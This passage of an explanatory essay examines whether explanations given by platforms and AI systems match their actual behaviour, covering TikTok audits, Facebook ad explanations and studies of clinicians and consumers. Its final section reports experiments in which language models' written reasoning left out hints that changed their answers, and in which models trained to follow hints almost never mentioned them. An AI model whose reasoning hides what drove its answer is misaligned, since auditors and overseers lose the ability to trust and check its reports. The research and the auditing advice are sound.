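The age of the finding matters too. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort of about nine person-months to reproduce earlier audits of the app, and concludes that such findings often hold only for a short time. The researchers focused on what personalises the feed, so the 34% still describes TikTok as it was by early 2024. They also requested the data that TikTok held on their accounts and found that, in some of their scenarios, the recommender might have ignored the accounts' likes and follows. A tester who compares explanations with behaviour should therefore check what the platform recorded. An ignored like could account for a reason missing from an explanation, but not for an explanation that cites a comment the user never wrote.

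False explanations can also mislead auditors. Solarova and colleagues warn that an auditor's reasoning is circular if it relies on a platform's own explanations to judge whether the platform complies with the law. An organisation can produce misleading explanations deliberately, which is another reason for someone else to check them.

### Facebook's reasons for showing an advertisement

Facebook's explanations of why users saw particular advertisements were mostly incomplete rather than false. For the 2018 conference paper *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues built a browser extension that collected 26,173 advertisements and their explanations from 35 volunteers. They then bought advertisements and aimed them at the volunteers, so they could compare the explanations with the advertiser's actual choices, which outside auditors seldom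 know.

Seventy-nine of these campaigns targeted two or three characteristics, and every volunteer who saw the advertisement had all of them. Facebook never named more than one in its explanation. When the characteristics were of the same type, it named the most common, which is usually the least informative. If an advertiser chose people interested in video games and photography, Facebook mentioned only video games, an interest it attributed to 915 million users.

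Andreou and colleagues specified no location in 65 of their Facebook ad campaigns, yet Facebook's explanations said that the advertiser may want to reach people in the place where the volunteer was. The researchers call this misleading rather than incorrect because of the word "may", and they did not think Facebook intended it.

The same Facebook explanations did well on consistency. Of 65 advertisements that reached more than one volunteer, 61 came with the same explanation for everyone, and the other four differed because the volunteers had different characteristics. But the explanations were nearly always incomplete, so fidelity has to be tested separately from consistency.

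Facebook later began listing more reasons for each advertisement, according to Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Makes it Easier to Understand Why an Ad is Shown*. But explanations based on the advertiser's choices were becoming less useful as Meta, Facebook's parent company, introduced tools that let its AI find the audience. With these tools, an advertiser may specify little beyond age and country. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 American users. For 67% of the advertisements for local businesses and services, the explanation gave only generic facts, such as that the user was an adult in the United States. Castleman and Korolova suspect that the AI tools are the reason, but they could not tell which advertisers had used them.

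Castleman and Korolova also tested whether users could act on what they learned. Facebook lets people choose to "See less" of a topic. They randomly assigned some participants to do this for parenting or weight control, and compared the advertisements those participants saw over about two weeks with those shown to other participants. The table shows the average share of advertisements on the topic, counting partly related ones as half.

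| Topic and group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, chose "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, comparison group | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, chose "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, comparison group | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Castleman and Korolova's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the "See less" control is ineffective. People who used it did better than the comparison group on both topics, by 8.5 percentage points for parenting and 5.6 for weight control. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 46 people used the control for parenting and 28 for weight control, and each contributed at most 22 advertisements, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also asked participants who saw no relevant advertisements to visit the websites of companies in the field, which gave advertisers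 a new reason to target them. The study does show that the control fell well short of stopping the advertisements, and that most explanations of the remaining ones gave users no clue about what else to try.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An accurate explanation may not help its reader notice that a model is wrong. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants could see how the model weighted each input, while others saw only its estimate. Those who saw the weights of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the weights made people worse at correcting a large error in the model's estimate for an unusual flat, apparently because the detail distracted them.

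Doctors have more expertise to draw on, but explanations did not protect them much either. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A reasonably good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with images highlighting the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. A model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients over 80, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced the loss to 9.1 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. The highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the diagnosis, yet most clinicians did not take this as a reason to distrust the model.

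Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People were less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to verify. Explanations helped little when checking them took as much effort as solving the maze. A reader can check a statement such as "you commented on similar videos" or "you missed a payment in May" just by remembering what she did, but a doctor checking an explanation of an X-ray model has to judge how the model works, which is difficult.

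This suggests that affected people could be good at catching errors in their own data. In a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their credit reports. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 13% saw their credit score change after they disputed the report. These people had expert help and full access to their files, so the study does not show how many would act on a short refusal letter.

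There is little field evidence on that question, but a lender could gather some cheaply by randomly sending refused applicants either a standard letter or one listing the recorded facts behind the refusal, then counting corrections and successful appeals. If the standard letter led 2% of applicants to obtain a correction and the detailed one 4%, a trial with about 1,140 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

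### What a language model's reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably influenced its answer, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%.

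The result was worse in a further experiment that trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in five of the six settings, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

In another 2025 test, which used no hints, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the same question with the rivers swapped. Some models repeatedly answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave contradictory justifications for 13% of the pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. Yet the same Claude model did poorly on the test with hints. A model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave out something that changed its answer, so a single score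 for the honesty of its reasoning would mean little.

METR repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with clues too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing, and the reasoning then almost always revealed the clue. Written reasoning is therefore more informative about a long calculation than about a simple bias, such as a preference for some names or postcodes, which can affect an answer without any working. All these figures describe models that their makers have since replaced, and newer ones may do better or worse.

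If an AI system's reasoning about one applicant does not mention her postcode, that is poor evidence that the postcode played no part in the decision. An auditor can learn more by reading the reasoning in many cases. If the reasoning mentioned the postcode in a quarter of the decisions it influenced, independently in each case, the auditor would have a 94% chance of finding at least one mention in ten such decisions. If the rate were 2%, the chance would be only 18%, and the auditor would do better to change the postcodes and run the applications again.
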